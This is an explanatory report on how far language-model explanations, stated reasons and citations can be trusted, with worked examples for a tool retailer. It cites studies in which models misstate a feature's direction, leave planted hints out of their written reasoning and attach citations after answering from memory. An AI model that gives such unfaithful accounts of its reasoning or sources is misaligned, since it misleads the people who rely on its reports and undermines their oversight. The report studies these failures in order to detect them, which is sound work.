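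In 86% of the errors of direction, the explanation gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that more experience goes with stability and commitment. Women and younger employees were more likely to have one to five years of experience, so they received more false explanations. The model gave the correct direction of the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men.

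Models also invented reasons when the evidence contained none. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three leading features pointed towards passing. Two of the models described some of these strengths as risks, and their explanations to students who had never failed a class said they had "faced challenges in the past". Asking the models to explain an unfavourable decision may have encouraged this. Thornby's prompt should allow the model to report that the main factors point against the decision.

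Software can catch many of these errors because the right answers are in the SHAP table. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 explanations by an older DeepSeek model, of which about 30 contained an error. They deliberately used the worst of four batches. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the explanation.
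2. Ordinary software compares these with the SHAP table and lists any mismatches.
3. A model revises the explanation, and the check runs again.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty explanations fell to six after one revision and three after two. The same check guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so the final count would not include any error it missed. Adding another model to improve the flow of the text made the results worse, leaving 25 to 28 explanations faulty. The added model's advice sometimes included reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense.

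The check also doesn't cover reasons that a model adds to the attributions. One explanation of a football prediction correctly stated that 22 fouls had lowered a team's chances of having the best player of the match, but added that this likely reflected "a lack of discipline". The SHAP table contained nothing about discipline. Thornby's explanation should therefore state that low orders from builders reduced the forecast by 120 drills, without adding that builders are losing confidence.

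### Asking a model for its own reasons

If a language model makes the recommendation itself, no table of attributions exists unless someone calculates one. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) notes that SHAP takes a lot of compute on language models because it needs many runs. Asking the model why it gave its answer takes much less compute, but the reply is also predicted text and may not match what drove the recommendation. For this reason, the explanation tool described in *EvalxNLP* (2025) uses a model only to put computed scores into words.

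Researchers often test a model's stated reasons by planting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer but the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently left out such hints. It also cites a 2026 study in which models kept producing reasoning long after their answer was fixed. Planted hints are artificial, but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in natural settings too.

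Written reasoning still tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the right answer, according to other studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. A written calculation of gross profit may therefore be better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a paragraph on why it prefers one supplier.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. Reasoning that meets only the first condition could be a convincing justification that played no part in producing the answer.

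A company can test stated reasons without access to the inside of a model. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that the model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. *Walk the Talk* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention. Suppose a model recommends that Thornby drop a supplier and gives late deliveries as the reason. Thornby could run the request 20 times on each of three versions of the file:

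| Version of the file | Runs that recommend dropping the supplier |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| Deliveries changed to on time | 17 of 20 |
| Supplier's name replaced with "Supplier A" | 6 of 20 |

In this invented result, the supplier's name affected the recommendation far more than its deliveries did, yet the name did not appear in the stated reason. A result like the second row is not conclusive alone, because if the supplier is also expensive, its price could justify dropping it even when deliveries are on time. The tester would then have to change the price and the delivery record together.

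*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares a model's stated reasons for credit decisions with SHAP values calculated for the same model, and treats a mismatch as a warning sign. A simpler option for Thornby's orders is to let the forecasting program make the recommendation and use the language model only to describe the attributions.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

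An accurate explanation is useful to a director only if it helps to separate good recommendations from bad ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone received a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also received a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

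The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, and much of the overall increase in reliance was on wrong predictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is a particular concern in a board meeting.

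The type of explanation may matter. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people difficult science and maths problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. The table shows how often they accepted the answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

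| What people received with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning increase false trust, but their results are more mixed. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who received no explanation. One-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers, but increased their acceptance of right answers by more. Only presenting arguments both for and against an answer led people to accept more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones. With 25 people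 in each group, even these differences could be due to chance.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about whether one party should trust another, and a model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The sample is very small, and if most of the explanations supported correct answers, the volunteers could have improved simply by following them, without getting better at spotting a wrong one.

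Thornby could use the format with arguments on both sides for its drill order. The software would list the low orders from builders and the month as reasons for a smaller order, and the promotion as a reason for a larger one. It could also show how uncertain the forecast is. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with a prediction alone. The buyer would learn more about how far to rely on the forecast from a range of 700 to 1,100 drills than from a persuasive paragraph about why it is 900.

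## Citing sources so that a reader can check them

A citation lets a director check a claim against the document behind it instead of judging the claim by how convincing it sounds. Take the claim "The Calder Homes contract ends on 31 January 2027". Its citation has to pass four tests:

- Existence: the cited document and page exist. A reference to page 40 of a 22-page agreement fails.
- Version: the document is the version that applies. If the two companies had later signed an amendment to the term, a citation of the original agreement would fail.
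- Support: the cited text supports the claim. Page 19 of the agreement gives the contract's term but fails on its own, because the start date is on page 2.
- Use: the model used the cited text to produce the claim. The citation fails if the date came from a salesperson's email and the model attached the agreement afterwards.

A reader who has the documents can check that a cited source exists, that it is the right version and that it supports the claim. It is much harder to check whether the model relied on the page it cites, because the text looks the same either way.

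### Citation recall and precision

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the two measures researchers usually use to score how well citations support claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that have accurate citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that are correct. Some claims need several citations, so in the example below a citation counts as correct only if it supplies something the claim needs and the claim's citations together fully support the claim.

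| Claim in Thornby's summary | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue fell 4.7%, to £48.2m | Accounts, p. 1 | Yes |
| Gross margin rose 0.5 percentage points, to 31.4% | Accounts, p. 1 | Yes |
| Calder Homes provides 22% of revenue | Sales report, p. 3 | Yes |
| The Calder Homes contract ends in January 2027 | Agreement, p. 19 | No, the start date is missing |
| A delayed shipment may partly explain the fall in revenue | None | – |

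Three of the five claims have adequate citations, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Three of the four citations are correct, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Adding a citation to page 2 of the agreement for the contract claim raises recall to 4/5, or 80%, and precision to 5/5, or 100%. Citing the manager's memo for the shipment claim then raises recall to 100% as well.

A model can easily score well on precision or recall alone. If it deleted the citation to page 19, precision would rise to 100% while recall stayed at 60%. If it cited all five pages after every claim, recall would be 100%, but precision would be 24% because only 6 of the 25 citations would be needed, and a director might have to open all five pages to check one sentence.

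### Five ways to produce a citation

| Method | Exists | Right version | Supports the claim | Model used it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the reference itself | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | Someone has to look up every reference |
| The model picks from the identifiers of retrieved passages | Guaranteed | Only if the search excludes old versions | No guarantee | No guarantee | Software must label passages and reject unknown labels |
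| The model quotes a passage and software matches the words | Guaranteed | Only if the search excludes old versions | No guarantee, but quick to judge | No guarantee | Longer text, and false alarms when a file has converted badly |
| Software finds references after drafting | Guaranteed | Only if the search excludes old versions | Only as reliable as the check for support | No | Another search and check for every claim |
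| A figure links to its database query | Guaranteed | Guaranteed if the link stores the data's date | Guaranteed for the number, not for its label | Guaranteed if software inserts the figure | Works only for computed figures, and someone must store the queries |

A model that writes its own references can pair a plausible title with the wrong author. Having the model cite passages only by identifier easily removes this risk. Suppose the software labels the retrieved passages P1 to P7. It rejects any draft that cites P9, and in an accepted draft it replaces each label with the file name and page before the reader sees it.

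Matching quotations help the reader more because they put the evidence beside the claim. Some model developers now offer this as a feature. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API, which returns the exact position of the cited characters in the source document. A genuine quotation can still mislead. The words "explain the fall in revenue" could match the operations manager's memo exactly but leave out "may partly", so Thornby should require whole sentences. Quotation also works badly for calculated claims. No document contains the sentence "Gross profit fell by about £0.5m", so the citation would have to show both quarters' figures and the calculation.

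Adding references after drafting works on any text, including text written by a person. But the search can only find a passage that agrees with a finished sentence, so Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. A system can come closer to guaranteeing that the model used the cited evidence by choosing the evidence first and giving the model only those passages when it writes each sentence, though the model may still add something from its training.

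The best combination for Thornby is probably an identifier and a full quoted sentence for each claim from a document, and a link to the query for each figure. The definition of the measure needs to appear next to the link, because few directors can read SQL well enough to notice a missing filter.

### How good the citations in current products are

Most published measurements cover assistants and research agents that search the web. Onweller and colleagues at PwC gave 14 models 130 research questions and tested every citation in the resulting reports. They used software to check whether each link opened, then a judge model to assess whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it.

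| Model | Link opened | Page was on topic | Page supported the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader may check only that a link opens a page on the right topic, which would miss a large share of the faults for most of these models. The support figures may be somewhat too low, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, though it may not have been meant to cover them. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

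More searching made the cited pages less likely to support the facts attributed to them. With a limit of two tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported the facts in 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations, compared with 45.9% with ten calls and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 declined less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. A company that lets an agent search longer for a more thorough report should therefore expect to do more checking.

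In real use, the citation beside a claim often does not support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including about 48,700 responses that used web search. The researchers also gave 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models. Across the two settings, the citation immediately after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. Other citations in the same response supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the response did not cite, and at least 15–20% had no support in any of the cited or returned pages. These unsupported claims were also less accurate. For ChatGPT, they had an average factuality score of 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for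 claims that the adjacent citation supported.

The 30–46% figure is close to a strict form of citation recall that counts only the adjacent citation. Thornby could raise this figure by having software reject any sentence that its own citation does not support, even if the evidence is elsewhere in the search results.

Amani and colleagues estimate that 1–2% of links are invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports 3–13% for ten older systems, based on 296 to 11,309 web addresses per system. An address counted as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, had no copy. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed. In a further set of 168,021 addresses from three models, 8.2% did not open.

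Dead web addresses in citations are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave models a short program that tests each address, and let them replace the dead ones. On 435 questions, the share of dead addresses fell from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10–20% of addresses remained unclassified, mostly because websites block automated visits or charge for access. The small model GPT-5 nano ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged.

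Real references can still be useless. *BizSage* (2026) describes a system for business research and compares it with others on 20 literature surveys each. None of the new system's 894 citations was invented. Another system, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented citations, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields.

These percentages come from tests on the open web, and nearly all the models have successors. An assistant that searches a company's own files avoids dead links, but these studies provide no evidence that it would avoid citing pages that are on topic but don't support the claim.

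### Citations that are correct but unused

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a retrieved page that supports this. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have learned the answer in training and then attached a page that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

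They tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations:

1. The model answered questions from a public dataset, using five Wikipedia passages for each, and cited passages for short phrases such as "Emperor Penguin".
2. The researchers added one of those phrases to the end of a different passage. The phrase alone gave no evidence for the answer.
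3. The model answered again, and the researchers counted how often it now cited the altered passage.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document. The rate was 57% when the passage was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages count only cases where the new answer repeated the phrase.

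The headline figure of 57% applies to one model from 2024 under one condition. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 2,000 questions from four datasets. As a control, they also ran the same passages without the planted words and subtracted the result. When they planted four words in a relevant but uncited passage, 2.9% to 14.8% of citations moved to it, depending on the dataset.

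In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article was still available.

The control also exposed a flaw in one version of the test. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, the model cited that passage 79–90% of the time. It did so every time without the planted words, so the high rate came from how they had selected the passages. This is also a reason for caution about the original 55%. The lower rates in the repeat do not refute the 57%, because the repeat used a different model and different planted phrases.

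Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. This is plausible because a reward for correct answers does not depend on which passage the model cites.

Neither experiment shows directly where an answer came from. If a citation moves, matching words influenced the choice of source, but if it stays in place, the answer may still not be based on the cited source. Thornby can test this more directly by editing a copy of the Calder Homes agreement so that the term is 48 months instead of 36. A summary based on that page should then give January 2028 as the end date. If it still gives January 2027, the date came from another document or a guess.

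Whether the model used a cited page matters little to a director who opens the page and sees that it supports the claim, but it matters more for claims whose sources nobody opens. If a model answers from memory and attaches sources afterwards, its citations will look sound only until a contract or policy changes.

### Faulty references in two consulting reports

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an examination of the report's 45 citations. GPTZero gave a verdict on each citation and, where it could identify a likely source, on whether that source supports KPMG's claim. The table combines the two sets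 of verdicts.

| Verdict on the reference | Number | Source supports the claim | Partly | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure, usually because the title is wrong | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated, usually with several wrong details | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to identify | 12 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **45** | **12** | **7** | **14** |

By this count, 40 of the 45 references were faulty, though not all 40 were invented. For 28 of them, the investigators found a real source with a different title, author or date, and 11 of those sources supported the claim. The more serious finding for a reader is that 14 of the 33 identifiable sources did not support what KPMG wrote. Only one reference, about a Turkish bank's chatbot, was both cited correctly and found to support the claim.

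GPTZero has a product to sell, but other sources support its findings. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors and that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the report's claims about them. KPMG then withdrew the report, as Constantin (2026) describes in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the references and that nobody checked them, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the system used and the extent of AI involvement remain unconfirmed.

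In 2025, Deloitte refunded A$98,000 of its fee to the Australian government over a similar failure. An academic reading its 234-page report had noticed a reference to a book supposedly by a law professor at the University of Sydney, and knew that the book did not exist. GPTZero later checked the report's 141 citations and found problems with more than 30, including 19 hallucinations.

Different tests would have caught different faults:

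| Fault | Test that catches it |
|---|---|
| Deloitte cites a book that does not exist | Existence, by searching a library catalogue |
| KPMG gives wrong titles and authors for real pages | Existence, by looking up the full reference |
| KPMG's user numbers for the health company Doctolib seem to date from 2022 | Version |
| KPMG cites a 2019 press release for a Japanese railway's AI agents, and the release does not mention AI | Support |
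| KPMG cites a page on the Dutch telecoms firm KPN for its AI agents, but the "agents" on the page are human staff | Support, by reading the page |

The KPN example shows why searching for matching words is a poor way to test whether a source supports a claim, since the word "agents" is on the page. These cases don't show whether the writers or their software used the sources they cited. Testing that would require access to the system and the prompts.

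Faulty reports can also introduce errors into later work. GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing KPMG's report. A summary that faithfully repeated one of the report's false claims could have passed all four tests before the report was withdrawn. Thornby's system should therefore cite the original source of a fact, such as a company's own announcement, in preference to a consultant's account of it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported fabricated references in several publications by a third firm, PwC.

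### Whether readers open the citations

Critics can object that citations make a text look trustworthy even when nobody checks them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 303 people, provides the best evidence for this. Participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer, which had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations to pages taken at random from other people's questions.

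Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations increased trust more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Those who checked reported less trust, perhaps because doubt had led them to check. The stakes were low, so participants had less reason to check than a director deciding on a lease.

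Other studies find the same habit in different settings:

- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even with that instruction, the students clicked on or hovered over fewer than 25% of the references in every system. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.
- *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) surveyed users of a company's human resources assistant. Of these, 52% said they never or rarely clicked its sources, and 48% did so sometimes or often.
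- *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people very rarely clicked the sources inside Google's AI summaries. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one, though the pages also differed in other ways.

However, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that sources, unlike explanations, reduced reliance on wrong answers. Citations can therefore help readers reject errors, at least when the sources are relevant and readers have a reason to look at them.

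A citation can also be useful if only one reader opens it. Suppose each of Thornby's eight directors independently has a 10% chance of checking the date of the Calder Homes contract. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, which leaves a 43% chance that the board signs a lease without anyone having checked the date. The true risk may be higher, because directors who see a citation may each assume that a colleague has checked it.

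Thornby should therefore not rely on directors to check citations out of curiosity. Whoever submits the summary can open every citation for any fact that could change the decision on its own, and sign to confirm having done so. Software can check whether the remaining citations support their claims. People in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked, so a quoted sentence that is visible without a click has a better chance of being read. For the contract, the summary could print the passages giving the start date (page 2) and the 36-month term (page 19) under the claim.

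## Checking drafts and deciding whether a system can be used

Opening every citation takes time, so it helps if software removes the obvious errors before a person starts checking. Thornby can begin with exact comparisons of numbers, names and dates, which need no judgment, and then test each claim against the source. If no source exists, it can compare repeated answers to the same question instead.

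### Exact tests on numbers, names and dates

An exact test compares details in the draft with a list of approved values. Each figure on Thornby's list would have a measure, a period and a unit, for example "gross margin, change from second to third quarter, 0.5, percentage points". A program extracts the same items from the draft and looks for a match. In "Gross margin was up 0.5%", the number matches but the unit doesn't, so the draft fails. For a calculated figure, such as the 4.7% fall in revenue, the program repeats the calculation and allows for rounding. It checks names against a list of customers and suppliers, which catches "Calder House" in place of "Calder Homes". It also converts dates to one format, so that "the end of January 2027" matches 31 January 2027.

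The list should store amounts in full, as £48,200,000 instead of "48.2" under a "£m" heading. Thomson Reuters' *XBRL cuts AI errors in reading company filings, study finds* describes research on models reading accounts in XBRL, a tagged format that gives amounts in whole dollars. The format virtually eliminated errors of scale, such as overlooking an "in thousands" note. Other errors remained, and they were more common in footnotes and in large companies' filings.

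Recalculating a number can catch errors that a model misses when it audits the same text. *PaperAnchor* (2026) examined 300 numbers that AI writing agents had added or changed in 40 drafts, and about 4% were wrong. A person recalculated 122 of the 300 from the raw files and found 13 errors. Software that recomputed the numbers had caught 11 of these, while an auditing model had caught 2. The selection favoured the software, because it included all 24 numbers that the software had flagged and the auditing models had marked correct, but only 76 of those that the software had passed. The person also missed some errors by accepting written entries in a results file as evidence. Thornby should therefore check figures against the accounts, not against last month's commentary.

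Once the numbers are right, the remaining errors tend to be in the wording. For *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked four research papers written by AI systems and found one wrong number among 559, but five faulty claims among 150. The typical remaining error was a conclusion that covered more methods or settings than the study had tested. An exact test would pass such a sentence, as it would "A delayed shipment caused the fall in revenue".

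### Testing claims against the source

To check wording, a model can split the draft into claims that make sense on their own. For example, "It rose to 31.4%" becomes "Thornby's gross margin rose to 31.4% in the third quarter". A detector then searches the source for evidence of each claim, so the reviewer knows which sentence to look at.

Splitting can also hide an error. If the model splits the sentence about the shipment into "A shipment was delayed" and "Revenue fell", the papers support both claims, but the unsupported word "caused" is gone. Thornby should tell the model to keep causes, comparisons and hedges inside each claim, and test whether it does so on the shipment sentence.

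The alternative is to give a model the source and the whole draft and ask it to judge whether the source supports the draft. The model can then check how the claims relate, though it may miss one bad clause in a long text. Researchers compare such methods by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of hallucinated summaries that the detector flags and the percentage of sound ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

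Bao and colleagues tested 12 detectors in 2024 on FaithBench, the collection of disputed summaries described earlier. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. This figure applies only to disputed summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more detectors and left out the borderline cases, which probably accounts for some of the higher scores below.

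| Detector | Claim by claim | Whole summary | Whole summary, with human-labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a small specialised detector | 66.7% | 52.6% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 67.4% | 68.8% | 84.0% |

Splitting the summary helped the small detector but not the larger models. The small detector's score for whole summaries is probably too low, because Bao and colleagues used that detector to pick the difficult cases. The best method without examples was GPT-4o judging whole summaries, which averaged 77.4% across four collections, including easier ones.

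The right-hand column shows the gain from FaithJudge, a method that also gives the judge other summaries of the same article and the errors people marked in them. With nine such examples, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13%). More examples mainly helped it catch more errors. FaithJudge also raised balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1% in checking short descriptions of businesses written from structured data, which are similar to dashboard commentary.

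FaithJudge requires somebody to have already labelled several summaries of the same document, which nobody will have done for new board papers. It is therefore better suited to a fixed set of test documents that a company reuses whenever it changes its model. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, which sells hallucination detection. All the judges in the table now have successors, and a current model may do better, but Thornby would have to measure that on its own papers.

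Combining several checkers can help, depending on how a company combines them. Tamber and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges did no better on FaithBench than o3-mini alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted an error as caught if any of the AI reviewers found it. The best reviewer caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when any reviewer can raise one.

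### Repeated answers when there is no source

Suppose a Thornby analyst asks a model, without giving it any documents, for the typical gross margin of a tool retailer. The analyst has nothing to check the answer against, but can ask the question ten times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures the disagreement. Software sorts *N* answers into groups *C*₁ to *C*ₖ with the same meaning and calculates:

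SE = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* = |*Cᵢ*| / *N*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If five of ten answers give 30%, three give 35% and two give 40%, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. If all ten agree, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A high value means the model may be guessing.

A value of zero does not mean the answer is right. The model draws every answer from the same probabilities, so if a wrong answer is by far the likeliest, it will come up nearly every time. A model that learned a former chief executive's name from years of news coverage can give that name ten times out of ten. A model can also confuse two similar names in a document in the same way on each attempt.

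In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues at BNY reported that this method can fail badly on financial text. They had models summarise each of their invented financial documents ten times. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all the answers fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated case gets a higher score than a random sound one. It was 0.492 for GPT-5.4 and 0.504 for GPT-4.1 mini, no better than chance.

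The 99% does not prove that the models repeated the same error ten times, because the software put two summaries in the same group if their embeddings, the vectors that represent meaning, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two paragraphs that differ only in one revenue figure could easily pass that threshold. A variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of groups reached an AUROC of 0.750 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.468 for GPT-4.1 mini. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that its answers did contain useful differences. If Thornby uses repeated answers at all, it should compare the figures and names exactly.

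Pawar and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. On the financial summaries, the simplest score based on these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.611 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.560 for GPT-5.4. Tolerating more false alarms brought little improvement. The test used only 171 texts, and another model, GPT-4.1, labelled the hallucinations, so some labels may be wrong. Still, Thornby has its quarterly papers, and comparing a draft with them is a more direct test than checking whether the model's outputs are consistent.

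### What a detector's warning is worth

Suppose Thornby's system writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, and a detector flags 80% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound drafts | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | **170** | **830** | **1,000** |

Of the 170 flagged drafts, 80 (47%) are faulty, so more than half the warnings are false alarms even though the detector is right about most drafts. Among the 830 that pass, 20 (2.4%) are faulty. If somebody reads and corrects the 170 flagged drafts, only those 20 faulty ones remain, and the share of all 1,000 drafts that are faulty falls from 10% to 2%. That may be good enough for notes of a routine meeting, but one faulty draft in 50 is too many for board papers if nobody else checks them.

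If the drafting model improves, a larger share of the warnings will be false. With 20 faulty drafts in 1,000, the same detector catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 others, so 14% of its warnings are correct. Reviewers who find six false alarms for every real error may start to dismiss all the warnings.

The reverse can happen where errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of its 316 warnings (83%), an average of more than four real mistakes per paper. But the checker found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers planted. The share of warnings that are correct is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a detector misses, and a company needs both figures before it buys one.

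### What human reviewers catch

Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports a survey by Workiva, which sells reporting software. In it, 84% of finance, audit and sustainability executives were somewhat or very confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report, even without human review. Yet 26% said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company.

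Human reviewers also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite one experiment in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, with little difference between omissions and false statements. In another study they cite, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Finding an omission means redoing the work even with the source at hand, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues for legal drafting.

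The way software presents evidence affects the speed and quality of a review. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check AI answers about science news articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group received the full article, another the three most relevant passages, and another a model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

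| Evidence supplied | Time per correct judgment | Judgments that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups differed greatly in the errors that matter. People who read an AI explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, while participants were told that a different AI would check it. A model told to look for faults might do less harm. People with the full text were more accurate than people with an explanation when judging answers that combined information from several parts of an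 article.

Thornby's review screen should therefore show the passages beside each claim, with the whole document one click away, and hide the detector's result until the reviewer has decided. At 33 seconds a claim, a summary with 20 claims takes 11 minutes to check, compared with 15 minutes using whole documents. Board papers may take longer because they are harder to read than science news.

A better interface does not always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display of an AI agent's work. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 users of a literature review tool reported high trust in AI summaries without further checking, although the tool made them stop and confirm at set points. A ticked box confirming a review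 is therefore weak evidence that the user checked the summary.

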